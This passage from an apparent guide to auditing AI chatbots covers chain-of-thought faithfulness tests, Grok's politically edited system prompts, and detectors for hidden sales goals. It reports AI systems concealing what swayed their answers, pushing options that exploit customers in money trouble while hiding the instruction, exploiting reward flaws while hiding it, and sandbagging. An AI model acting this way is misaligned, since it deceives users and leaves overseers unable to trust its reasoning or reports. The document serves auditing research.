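### Planting a hint and looking for it in the trace

Researchers change the input in a similar way to measure faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reports what actually determined the answer. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. The faithfulness rate is then

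traces that mention the hint ÷ answers that the hint changed.

Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so detail is not a sign that a trace is faithful. When training rewards led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

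This design can understate how often traces mention a hint that changed the answer. Models sometimes change their answers at random, and on a question with four options some of those changes will land on the hinted one even though the hint had no influence. Suppose 100 answers moved to the hinted option, 20 of them by chance, and 40 traces mention the hint. The measured rate is 40 percent, but the hint changed only 80 answers, so the true rate is 50 percent. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model gets right without help, and hints that point to a specific wrong answer the model is unlikely to give by chance.

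Young ran a much larger version of the Anthropic test, with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, or 41,832 runs in all. The hints changed 10,276 answers, or 29 percent of those that could have changed. The share of traces that mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across all the models, 53.9 percent of traces mentioned the hint when it was a suggestion from the user.

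In a keyword count, the hint was mentioned in about 87.5 percent of the traces but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing the admission. A more mundane explanation is that answers usually give the solution without the reasoning that led to it. Either way, an auditor who sees only the answers will miss most of the mentions.

These percentages also depend on the classification method and the type of hint. Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In a test by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, which used 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6 percent of the harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of the helpful ones. Rates vary this much, so no model has a single faithfulness rate that an auditor can apply to a new case.

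### When the influence arrives through a search

Most of these experiments put the hint in the user's message, but Grok found Musk's opinions by searching. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters.

The researchers wrote 100 scenarios, including a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and gave each model material about the user's leanings, such as emails, notes or browsing history. The same text appeared in the user's message in some runs and as the result of a tool call in others. An AI judge checked whether the answer followed the user's leaning and, separately, whether the reasoning trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer. A trace that only mentioned the user's views did not count.

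Between 43 and 58 percent of the answers followed the user's leaning, depending on how the information arrived. In all 15 models, the traces of those answers recorded the decision to do so less often when the information came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. A second judge from another company gave higher rates for every model but found the same pattern.

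Telling the model to name its sources and explain how each one shaped the answer, an obvious remedy, narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because more answers followed a leaning in the user's own message without the trace recording that influence.

This experiment did not test Grok, and the researchers wrote the tool call into the conversation, whereas Grok chose to search. The result still suggests that auditors studying a case like Grok's should count the searches rather than the sentences about Musk, because the posts a search returns may shape the answer even if the model never mentions their influence.

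### Why silence proves little

Suppose an auditor thinks a hint is as likely as not to have swayed an answer, then finds that the trace doesn't mention the hint. If the model reports such influences 25 percent of the time, its traces would omit the hint in 75 percent of the cases where it swayed the answer and in nearly all the cases where it didn't. The omission therefore lowers the chance that the hint swayed the answer only from 50 percent to about 43 percent (0.75 ÷ 1.75). Even if the hint had swayed three answers in a row, there would be a 42 percent chance that none of the three traces mentioned it.

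A model's stated reason tells an auditor more than no reason would, but it can also mislead. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models kept reasoning long after they had settled on an answer, so part of the trace played no role in reaching it. Models can also give unfaithful reasons without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and support it with different arguments. An auditor could ask whether the Rhine is longer than the Elbe and, in a new chat, whether the Elbe is longer than the Rhine. If the model says yes both times and gives a plausible argument for each answer, at least one of the arguments didn't come from the facts.

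Traces are still useful, though. For *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), researchers had one model predict how another would behave, with and without the second model's explanations of its own answers. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best ones corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Reasoning traces gave the same result. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites earlier findings that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to get the answer right. A model usually needs its reasoning for a hard calculation, but probably not for a one-word opinion on a war.

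A stated reason is best treated as a prediction. If the reason given in a trace is the user's location, then changing the location should change the answer, and the auditor can test this by running the question 20 times with each location. If the answers stay the same, the stated reason was wrong or at least not needed. If they change, the auditor has evidence of the location's effect that doesn't depend on the trace.

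Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a trace can be unfaithful, each of which needs a different test:

| What may be wrong | How to test it | Can an outsider do this with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| The model settled on an answer first and made up the reasons | Plant a cue and see whether the trace mentions it | Yes, if the product shows the trace |
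| The model needs to write the trace, but the words don't describe its computation | Cut or alter the trace and see whether the answer gets worse | Usually not |
| The exact wording carries hidden information | Paraphrase the trace and see whether the answer gets worse | Usually not |

The last two tests require putting an edited trace back into the model, which the companies mostly prevent. When Claude's reasoning is hidden, for example, developers get an encrypted copy to send back, and the server ignores any text they add to it.

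Reasoning traces may also be getting less informative. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI described a "substantial decrease" in how well the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can be monitored. That model can do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning, and it has more control over the reasoning it writes. Google called its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning remained readable.

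### Who shows what in late 2026

The trace that Willison read was already unusual, and full traces have since become rarer. The companies' documentation for developers gives the clearest picture:

| Model and date of documentation | What the company's API returns |
|---|---|
| Claude, November 2026 | A summary; hidden by default on the newest models |
| GPT-5.5, June 2026 | A summary, on request |
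| Gemini, September 2026 | A summary, on request, and sometimes an empty one |
| Grok 4.7, November 2026 | A summary, with the rest encrypted |
| DeepSeek V4 | The reasoning text itself, in a separate field |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *Thinking*, which states that no setting returns the raw reasoning. The other rows come from OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, Google's *Gemini thinking*, SpaceXSI's *Reasoning* (the current documentation for Grok) and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*.

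A chat product can show more or less of a model's reasoning than its API does, and an interface update can change that overnight. APIs for the same model can also differ. Google Cloud's *Reasoning for Grok Models* explains that developers who use Grok through Google's servers get a count of the reasoning tokens (word fragments) but no separate reasoning text. An auditor should therefore check what the product displays on the day of the test and save a screenshot.

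A separate model writes the summaries of Claude's reasoning. Anthropic says the summaries keep the key ideas, but auditors often care about details, such as a passing remark that the user seems to want a particular answer. If 25 percent of full traces mention a hint and the summarizer keeps 60 percent of those mentions, an auditor will find the hint in 15 percent of summaries. Nobody outside the company can tell how often the model didn't mention the hint and how often the summarizer left it out.

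Token counts indicate roughly how much of the reasoning a summary leaves out. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning tokens. If the summary of such a response is 60 words long, the auditor knows that it leaves out most of the reasoning, but not what that reasoning contained.

Summaries can also be missing when auditors most want them. A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* acknowledged that summaries for o3, an older model, were sometimes absent, particularly when the request included tools. Asking the chatbot to write its reasoning in the answer isn't a good substitute, because Anthropic warns that several of its newest models may refuse such requests, and an explanation written for the user is new text, not a record of the earlier reasoning.

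According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return summaries instead. People outside Anthropic could therefore have repeated the 2025 hint test on full traces from Claude 3.7, but they cannot do so through the API of a newer Claude model.

### What DeepSeek's published weights allow

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, shows its models' reasoning and publishes their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with enough hardware, or an account with a hosting company, can run the same model without DeepSeek's app. An auditor can ask the app, DeepSeek's API and an independent copy the same question, and compare the answers and reasoning traces.

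If DeepSeek's app refuses a question about a banned protest in 80 of 100 runs, but an independent copy of the model refuses in only 10 of 100, the model is able to answer and something in the product, such as a system prompt or a filter, is probably blocking it. If both refuse 80 times, the cause is more likely in the weights. The traces can narrow it down further, since one that discusses the protest at length before a refusal shows that the model had the information.

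This works only if the copy is a fair match. Hosting companies differ, and the app may run a newer version than the one DeepSeek published. DeepSeek's API also ignores the temperature setting when the model is reasoning, so an auditor can't reduce the randomness there. The API is useful as a middle step because if its answers match the independent copy's and the app's don't, the difference probably comes from the app.

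The study by Gema and colleagues illustrates what published weights make possible, since it included two versions of DeepSeek V4 with full traces. In the smaller version, V4 Flash, the share of answers that followed the user's leaning without the trace recording that decision was 17 percentage points higher when the information came from a tool. The instruction to name sources reduced this unrecorded influence from tools in both versions. Letting the larger version, V4 Pro, reason for longer made no detectable difference.

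That test covered the models, not DeepSeek's app, but an auditor could repeat part of it in the app. The auditor could paste in each of the 100 scenarios twice, once with each of the two opposing leanings in the user's message, for a total of 200 prompts. If 58 percent of the answers followed the leaning, as they did across all 15 models when the message stated it openly, the auditor would have about 116 traces to check. The share of those traces that recorded the decision would have a margin of error of around 9 points, or somewhat more because the prompts come in pairs. A gap of 20 points between the app and the independent copy would then be worth investigating.

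Auditors with an independent copy of the model can also edit a trace and let the model continue from the altered version. This lets them run the two tests in Davies and Bearman's list that are usually impossible on closed models.

### Rules for quoting a trace

1. Name what was on the screen. A full trace, a company's summary and a list of searches are different things, and readers will assume that they are seeing the model's own words unless the article corrects them. Publish the usual record of the run with it.

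2. Report actions and reasons with different verbs. "Grok searched X for Musk's posts" is a statement of fact if the search results are there. "Grok wrote that his stance could provide context" is accurate too. "Grok answered 'Israel' because of Musk" goes beyond the evidence in the trace.

3. Give the number of runs, including those that went the other way. Willison published the contrary example alongside his own, which made his finding more credible.

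4. Don't treat silence as a denial. If a trace never mentions a user's religion, the most an auditor can write is that the trace didn't mention it.

5. Change the input before claiming a cause, and publish the rates on both sides. If there isn't time for that, call the stated reason a lead.

6. Leave out the chatbot's own answers about whether it has secret instructions, or print them only next to the logged searches and whatever the company has said.

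## Rerunning Grok with its old instructions, and the question of intent

People who watched Grok look up Musk's posts couldn't tell whether anyone at xAI wanted it to. *The New York Times* got closer to an answer in September 2025. For *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, its reporters ran Grok under system prompts from different dates and compared the answers. They could do this because xAI had started publishing its prompts in May, after Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations for a day.

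### One model, several sets of instructions

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the Times reporters sent Grok 41 political questions through its API. The questions came from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago. The reporters put a system prompt that xAI had used at some point that year before the questions, then repeated the test with the next prompt. They examined thousands of answers, according to WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

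Simply asking Grok the questions in May and again in July would have mixed two causes. Let Y(m, p) be how far to the right the answers lean with model m and system prompt p. The change that users saw between May and July is then the sum of two differences:

Y(July model, July prompt) − Y(July model, May prompt)

plus

Y(July model, May prompt) − Y(May model, May prompt).

The top line is the effect of the new instructions, and the bottom line is the effect of any changes to the model. The reporters ran a matched-pair test in which they changed only the system prompt and kept the model the same, so they measured only the effect of the instructions. Chance can still produce differences, but repeated runs control for that.

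FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the *Times* as reporting that, by July 11, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The Decoder writes that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics, which is a different claim, because an answer can move left and still be conservative.

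One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to say "without neutral statistics". Under the July 6 prompt, which told it to give "politically incorrect" answers, it replied that the left was associated with more violent incidents. However, heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that xAI's first update after Grok's antisemitic posts in early July pushed the answers sharply left, and that the company reversed the shift within days.

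The counts are weaker evidence of a general shift to the right than they may seem. A third of 41 is about 14 questions, which leaves between 21 and 27 that moved right. If new instructions were equally likely to move each answer either way, a split at least that uneven would occur 6 to 31 percent of the time, depending on the exact count. The individual shifts may well be real, since the reporters had many answers to compare, but 41 other questions might not have shown the same overall shift. The pattern by topic is more interesting than the total, because it suggests that one set of instructions can push economic and social answers in opposite directions.

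The reporters also put the questions to "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This control shows that the slant in the public version came mainly from the instructions, not the underlying model. The Decoder goes further and calls the slant "the result of deliberate editorial choices". The test supports the claim that editorial choices produced the slant, but showing that those choices were deliberate requires other evidence.

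That control may no longer be available. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a test of Grok 4.7 by the research team Convovo in October 2026. The team added no system prompt, but each request still carried about 1,240 input tokens that the researchers could neither read nor remove. They asked Grok through the API whom to vote for in 479 American elections, three times each, with web search on and an instruction not to hedge. Of the 1,038 answers that named a major-party candidate, 92 percent chose the Republican. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 percent of its comparable answers. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of Grok's preference came from the model, the hidden tokens or the search results.

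Convovo's follow-up shows why auditors should change one thing at a time. Convovo turned search off and also listed the candidates' names and parties in the question, and Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Either change could explain the refusals. Convovo also asked the original question with search off, and comparing those results with the main test isolates the effect of search.

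### What the reruns miss

Rerunning old prompts on one model can't reveal what xAI changed by retraining it. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) found a large difference between two releases, Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. Scripted users revealed their politics in small talk, asked about abortion and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On a scale where 10 means fully in favor of legal abortion, Grok 3's answers to strongly liberal users averaged 9.2. Grok 4.3's answers to similar users averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, but it still gave strong conservatives answers that matched their views (0.83).

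Timoneda's comparison can't separate the model's effects from those of other parts of the service, and it was possible only because he had saved the February conversations. Grok 3 can no longer be queried, so auditors can't rerun old instructions on it even if they saved them. They have to run such tests while a model is still available.

Like API tests generally, the reruns also omit most of the context Grok has on X, where it reads the thread it is replying to and can search for other posts. The published prompts can also be incomplete. xAI blamed the antisemitic posts of July on three instructions, at least one of which was missing from its published prompts, so a reporter who reran only the published text for that week would not have tested all the instructions xAI blamed.

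Successive prompts can also differ in several places. The July 6 version told Grok to be "politically incorrect" and, Fortune (2025) reported, to assume that some information from the media was biased. Comparing whole prompts shows only the combined effect of the edits. To find out what one line did, an auditor would add only that line to the May prompt, then remove only that line from the July one. If the line's effect differs between the two tests, it depends on the rest of the prompt.

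The choice of questions is another difficulty. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight models in 14 languages on the Political Compass, a popular questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. It concludes that a single run is an unreliable measure of a model's politics, because the language, the wording of the instructions and the answer format all change the score. The *Times* avoided part of this problem by collecting many answers and comparing Grok with itself. But someone still had to decide which of two free-text answers was further to the right, and a refusal is hard to place on a left-right scale.

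The same chatbot can look political or ordinary depending on the questions it is asked. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven chatbots political quizzes and found that their answers generally hadn't changed, with Grok the one noticeable exception. PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding* covers a study that asked chatbots to judge factual claims instead. Grok answered that humans are warming the climate, that creationism is false and that Trump is not truthful, in much the same terms as its rivals. Both results can be right, because a company may shift a chatbot's opinions on taxes without changing its answers on evolution.

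### Detecting a change when the instructions are secret

Most companies publish less than xAI did, so an auditor may have nothing to rerun. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts a statistical test that looks for a changed system prompt using only the chatbot's answers. The auditor asks each question in a set several times, then does the same again later. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists for each period and calculates how similar the two averages are. It then shuffles the "earlier" and "later" labels within each question many times. If the shuffled groups are almost always more similar to each other than the real ones, the answers have probably changed.

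The researchers tried this on Grok 4 with xAI's published prompt and a version they had edited to favor a conservative Christian worldview. The test flagged all 37 comparisons in which the prompt had changed and none of the 13 in which it hadn't. The task was fairly easy, since all 37 used the same altered prompt. A typing error in a system prompt can also trigger the test, so a positive result doesn't mean that the politics have changed. An outsider watching a live chatbot also can't hold the model fixed, as the researchers did, so a positive result there means only that something changed.

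### Five claims an auditor might make

Suppose an auditor suspects that a company has slanted its chatbot. That accusation contains five claims, each harder to establish than the one before:

1. The answers show a pattern.
2. A particular component, such as the system prompt, causes it.
3. Someone changed that component.
4. Whoever changed it knew what the effect would be.
5. They wanted that effect.

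Audits got stuck between the first two long before chatbots. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney published *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, a study she began after a search for her own name brought up an ad asking whether she had been arrested. She searched for more than 2,000 full names whose first names were given mostly to Black babies or mostly to white babies. On the Reuters website, 60 percent of one background-check company's ads for the Black-identifying names suggested an arrest, compared with 48 percent for the white-identifying names. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a thousand such studies.

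The pattern was clear, but Sweeney couldn't say who or what had produced it. The advertiser might have chosen harsher wording for Black names, though it told her it had supplied the same texts for groups of last names, regardless of first name. Or users might have clicked more often on arrest ads for Black names. Google's system was designed to show whichever text got more clicks, so the users' prejudice would have produced the pattern without anyone at either company choosing it. An auditor could test this by buying ads with the same set of texts for both groups of names. If clicks were the cause, the gap in how often arrest ads appeared would start near zero and grow.

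The *Times* could go further than Sweeney because it could change the suspected component, Grok's instructions, and see the answers change. xAI's dated edits then showed that someone had changed those instructions. Two earlier episodes make it easier to discuss whether whoever did so knew about the effect and wanted it.

### Three episodes and xAI's explanations

In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. PolitiFact recounts that the instruction kept Grok from naming Musk when people asked who spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone, believing it would help. xAI removed the line. The intended effect is clear from the wording, so no statistics are needed to show it. Whether the employee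 acted alone is still disputed.

On May 14, Grok began replying to unrelated posts on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that white South Africans are the targets of an extermination campaign. xAI said that someone had modified the prompt without authorization, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated the company's policies and values. The company promised to publish its prompts and add checks on who could edit them. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that xAI left important details unexplained, and that Musk often posts claims about violence against white South Africans. According to Kröger and Barkett, the altered prompt never became public, so nobody outside xAI can rerun it.

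The third episode began in June, when Grok wrote that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On July 4 he announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly", and that weekend the company added the lines about political incorrectness and biased media. After the antisemitic posts, xAI apologized and withdrew the "politically incorrect" line. By July 11 it had instructed Grok not to blindly trust mainstream media. On July 15, according to The Decoder, xAI brought back an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers.

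| Claim | February: ignored sources | May: "white genocide" | July: edits after Musk's complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pattern in the answers | Yes, from users' examples | Yes, in many public replies | Yes, on 41 questions |
| The system prompt caused it | Very likely, from the wording | xAI said so | Yes, from the reruns |
| Someone changed the prompt | xAI blamed one employee | xAI blamed an unauthorized change | Yes, in dated public edits |
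| They knew the effect | Almost certainly | Probably, but perhaps not that it would intrude on unrelated posts | Partly, and better by July 15 |
| They wanted it | The employee did; xAI disowned it | Someone apparently wanted the message; xAI disowned it | Musk wanted some answers changed; the overall shift is less clear |

Two of the strongest entries come from documents and admissions, not testing. Rerunning Grok with its February prompt could show how well the instruction worked, but would reveal little about why someone wrote it.

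The July 15 change is mainly evidence of what xAI's staff knew. Before July 8, they might not have realized how Grok would respond to an instruction to be politically incorrect. By July 15, they had seen it praise Hitler and had withdrawn the instruction. They must have known the risk when they restored it, although they may have believed that their other edits had fixed the problem.

### How the law separates effect from intent

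American employment law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race, and proving it requires showing intent. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but excludes one group much more than another. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that such a rule can be illegal even if the employer meant no harm, unless the job requires it. If an audit finds a racial gap, that is direct evidence of disparate impact but only circumstantial evidence of intent.

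The law also distinguishes between foreseeing an effect and intending it. Massachusetts gave veterans priority for state jobs, which shut out most women because nearly all veterans were men. The legislators must have known this, but in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that intending to discriminate means acting "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. Under that test, a company that tells its chatbot to distrust the media, knowing that the answers will become more conservative, hasn't necessarily intended that effect.

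Federal discrimination law doesn't regulate the political slant of a chatbot's answers, so it doesn't make xAI's edits illegal. But courts, like auditors, have to infer intent from incomplete evidence, and they have developed ways to do it. In *Village of Arlington Heights* (1977), the Supreme Court listed kinds of evidence that judges may use to infer a hidden purpose, including the sequence of events before a decision, departures from normal procedure and statements by the people who made it.

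### The case for inferring intent

By those standards, the case against xAI is substantial. Musk, who controls the company, publicly objected to an answer as too favorable to the left, promised to change it, and then announced an improvement. Days later, new instructions appeared that moved the answer the way he wanted. Because he made the promise before the edits, a coincidence is much less likely than it would be if an auditor had only the dates.

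In one example, a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization. Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation", and Musk said he would "fix that by morning". WBUR reports that the new answer was "low fertility rates". The question has dozens of plausible answers, including war, debt and climate change, so a random change would have been unlikely to produce one of Musk's best-known worries.

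The repeated edits strengthen the case for intent. One faulty edit might be an accident, but the February instruction protected Musk, the May one promoted a claim he often makes, and the July ones followed his complaints. The company's marketing also suggests intent. Miller (2026) reports in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* that Musk promoted Grok 4.20 in March 2026 as "BASED", internet slang of approval for defying liberal opinion. Since he advertised this political quality, he presumably wanted Grok to have it, at least by then.

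### The case against

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks because xAI changed the prompts at least five times between July 6 and July 15. In those ten days, any complaint from Musk had about an even chance of being followed by an edit the next day, whether or not anyone at xAI had read it. Musk also complains about Grok often. Journalists tend to remember the complaints that were followed by a change, and nobody has published a count of those that weren't.

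The results don't look much like a well-executed plan either. About a third of the answers moved left, and one update moved them sharply left overall. xAI's instructions were also inconsistent. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reports that on July 12 the version of Grok on X was given an instruction not to answer from Musk's stated beliefs. A company that only wanted Grok to repeat Musk's opinions would have no reason to write that, except perhaps to quiet the criticism of Grok's searches for his posts.

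xAI can also give a different reason for the edits. It says that it wants Grok to be politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking", and the July 6 instruction permitted politically incorrect claims only if they were well substantiated. Musk may sincerely believe that the media lean left and that correcting for this makes answers more accurate. In that case he wanted accuracy as he sees it, and the shift to the right was how he expected it to look. His critics would reply that this is still a wish to move the answers right. The disagreement is then about his motive for wanting the effect, which no comparison of answers can settle.

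Finally, an individual employee's intent may not be the company's. xAI blamed the February and May incidents on individuals who acted without permission. Those explanations are convenient, and two such incidents in three months suggest at least that xAI was careless about who could edit the prompt. But that carelessness doesn't show that the company wanted the effects of the edits.

The evidence supports saying that Musk wanted particular answers changed and that xAI's edits moved many answers to the right. It doesn't show that anyone planned the whole pattern the *Times* measured, including the third of answers that moved left. Journalists can report Musk's promises alongside the measured effect, and leave out the word "deliberate" unless they specify which change they mean.

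A more systematic test of the timing would start with a complete list of Musk's complaints about Grok's answers. For each one, the auditor would choose a similar political question he hadn't complained about, then run both questions under the prompts from before and after the complaint. Suppose 14 of 20 answers he disliked moved toward his view, against 4 of the 20 comparison answers. Chance would produce a gap that wide in only about one of 270 such tests, and frequent editing couldn't explain it, because the same edits applied to both groups. The result would be good evidence that xAI's staff were responding to his complaints. To learn how they thought the edits would affect Grok's other answers, an auditor would need their messages to one another, or testimony like that given by American Airlines' president about SABRE.

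## Tests on chatbots with a known hidden aim

Researchers test auditing methods by giving a chatbot a hidden aim and seeing whether auditors can find it. This lets them measure how often a method leads auditors to accuse an honest company or clear a dishonest one. Audits of commercial chatbots such as xAI's Grok can't measure this, because nobody outside the company can check a verdict about what it wanted from the chatbot.

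### An assistant that pushes the voucher

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the kind of assistant that companies put on their websites. In one scenario, a customer who is very short of money asks an airline's assistant to help choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. With no goal in its system prompt, the assistant recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. When the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it strongly suggested the voucher, "considering how tight things are right now".

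The researchers wrote 540 two-option decisions like this one, in 12 fields from travel to health, and tested 15 models. They first asked each model for its choice 20 times without giving it a goal. They kept a scenario for that model only if at least 12 answers were clear and 80 percent of those agreed, and then made the other option the goal. They could then attribute an increase in recommendations of that option to the instruction.

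Each customer message also disclosed distress, money trouble, little knowledge of the subject or having nobody to talk to. Each was paired with a message that stated the opposite, for example that money was not an issue. Some system prompts gave the chatbot no goal. Others stated the goal plainly, added an order to hide it, called it company policy, or offered 100 points for achieving it. With two replies to every combination, the test produced 619,600 replies.

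The nine models with downloadable weights pushed the goal option in 13.9 percent of replies when they had no goal and in 54.1 percent when the prompt stated one plainly. The three Gemini models did so in 86 to 91 percent of replies when the goal was stated plainly. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in at most 2.1 percent of replies under any instruction.

To see whether the assistants were exploiting weak spots, the researchers counted replies that used the customer's circumstances as a reason to take the option. They then calculated

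(rate with goal − rate without goal, for vulnerable customers) − (the same difference for the matched customers).

For the nine downloadable models with a plainly stated goal, the result was 10.4 percentage points for customers in money trouble, 6.7 for those in distress, and slightly negative for those who knew little about the subject.

### What the conversation gives away

The auditor in this study sees the customer's message and the reply, but not the system prompt. Jiang and colleagues trained small language models as detectors only on replies from the downloadable models with plainly stated goals. They tested the detectors on new scenarios, other instructions and six closed models from OpenAI and Google.

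A detector that only spotted persuasion would be useless here, because it would flag almost every chatbot turn. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 turns, although nobody had told the chatbots to persuade. The harder task is to distinguish pushes that exploit the customer's circumstances from ordinary salesmanship. The best detector was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. General-purpose chatbots with no training for the task reached at most 62 percent.

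The best detector did worse with some of the customers who most needed protection. When a customer mentioned money trouble, the detector missed 29 percent of the downloadable models' exploitative pushes, compared with 10 percent for customers without money worries. One likely reason is that sentences that comfort someone about debt use much the same words as sentences that exploit it.

Those tests used equal numbers of guilty and innocent replies. In a more realistic mix, where 9.1 percent of replies were exploitative pushes, the best detector caught 67 percent of them, and 65 percent of its flags were correct, which means it wrongly flagged about 3.6 percent of the other replies. These rates may overstate the detectors' accuracy, because the detection tests used only replies that two AI judges had labeled the same way, which removes many borderline cases.

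It is much harder to tell whether a hidden instruction caused a push. Jiang and colleagues measured how often a detector scored a push made under an instruction higher than one made without, so chance is 50 percent. For the closed models, the detector did this 94 percent of the time when the prompt stated the goal plainly and 53 percent when the prompt ordered the assistant to hide the goal. Two people who judged 50 pushes from the hidden-goal test were right 56 and 66 percent of the time. The exploitation itself was still detectable, scoring 90 percent on the same kind of measure.

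Adding hidden-goal examples to the detectors' training data raised their score from 53 percent to 84 percent. Auditors can produce such examples with downloadable models, but they have to guess how a company words its instructions. Detectors trained on some methods of hiding a goal scored about 80 percent on a method they had not been trained on.

### From flagged replies to an accusation

Jiang and colleagues classify single replies, not whole assistants, so they don't estimate how many conversations an auditor needs before accusing a company, but their figures allow a rough calculation. Half the replies in the realistic mix came from assistants with a goal and half from assistants without one. Suppose 15 percent of the first group's replies and 3 percent of the second group's were exploitative pushes, which fits the overall rate of 9.1 percent. The detector would then flag about 13 percent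 of replies from assistants with a goal and 5.5 percent of replies from those without one.

An auditor could hold 100 conversations with each assistant and accuse any assistant with nine or more flagged replies. This would catch 92 percent of the manipulative assistants and wrongly accuse 10 percent of the honest ones. The conversations should be separate. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a study of detecting swapped models, points out that a longer answer is no substitute for another query, because the words within one answer depend on each other.

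A test that catches 90 percent of offenders with 10 percent false alarms sounds good enough to publish. But suppose only 5 percent of assistants are manipulative. Among 1,000 assistants, the test catches 45 of the 50 manipulative ones and also flags 95 of the 950 honest ones. Only 45 of the 140 accused assistants, or about one in three, are guilty. In general,

share of accused who are guilty = bh ÷ (bh + (1 − b)f),

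where b is the share of assistants that are manipulative, h is the catch rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

Catching every offender would raise the share of correct accusations only from 32 to 34 percent. Reducing false alarms would raise it far more. With 180 conversations per assistant and a threshold of 18 flags, the auditor would still catch about 91 percent of offenders but would accuse only about 1 percent of honest assistants, so about 80 percent of its accusations would be correct.

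The share of flags that are correct also depends on which assistants the auditor tests. If the auditor tests only those that customers complain about, and half of them are manipulative, even the 100-conversation test would be correct for 90 percent of the assistants it flags.

All of this assumes the detector's mistakes are random. An honest assistant with a warm manner might mention customers' worries in nearly every chat, and the detector might flag it each time. More conversations would then make the false accusation look more certain, so somebody has to read the flagged replies before publishing.

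### Four teams and one hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic tested human investigators on a model with a broader aim. The company trained it to exploit flaws in the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three teams found it. Those three could study the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts through an API, which is roughly the access an outside auditor has.

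The result suggests that access matters, but it comes from only four teams. If access had made no difference and one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the API team. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show how much either contributed.

The exercise had no innocent models, so it couldn't measure false accusations. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute mixed three innocent models with two that hid their abilities. In their first verdicts, the investigators accused all three innocent models and identified only one of the two that hid their abilities.

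### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

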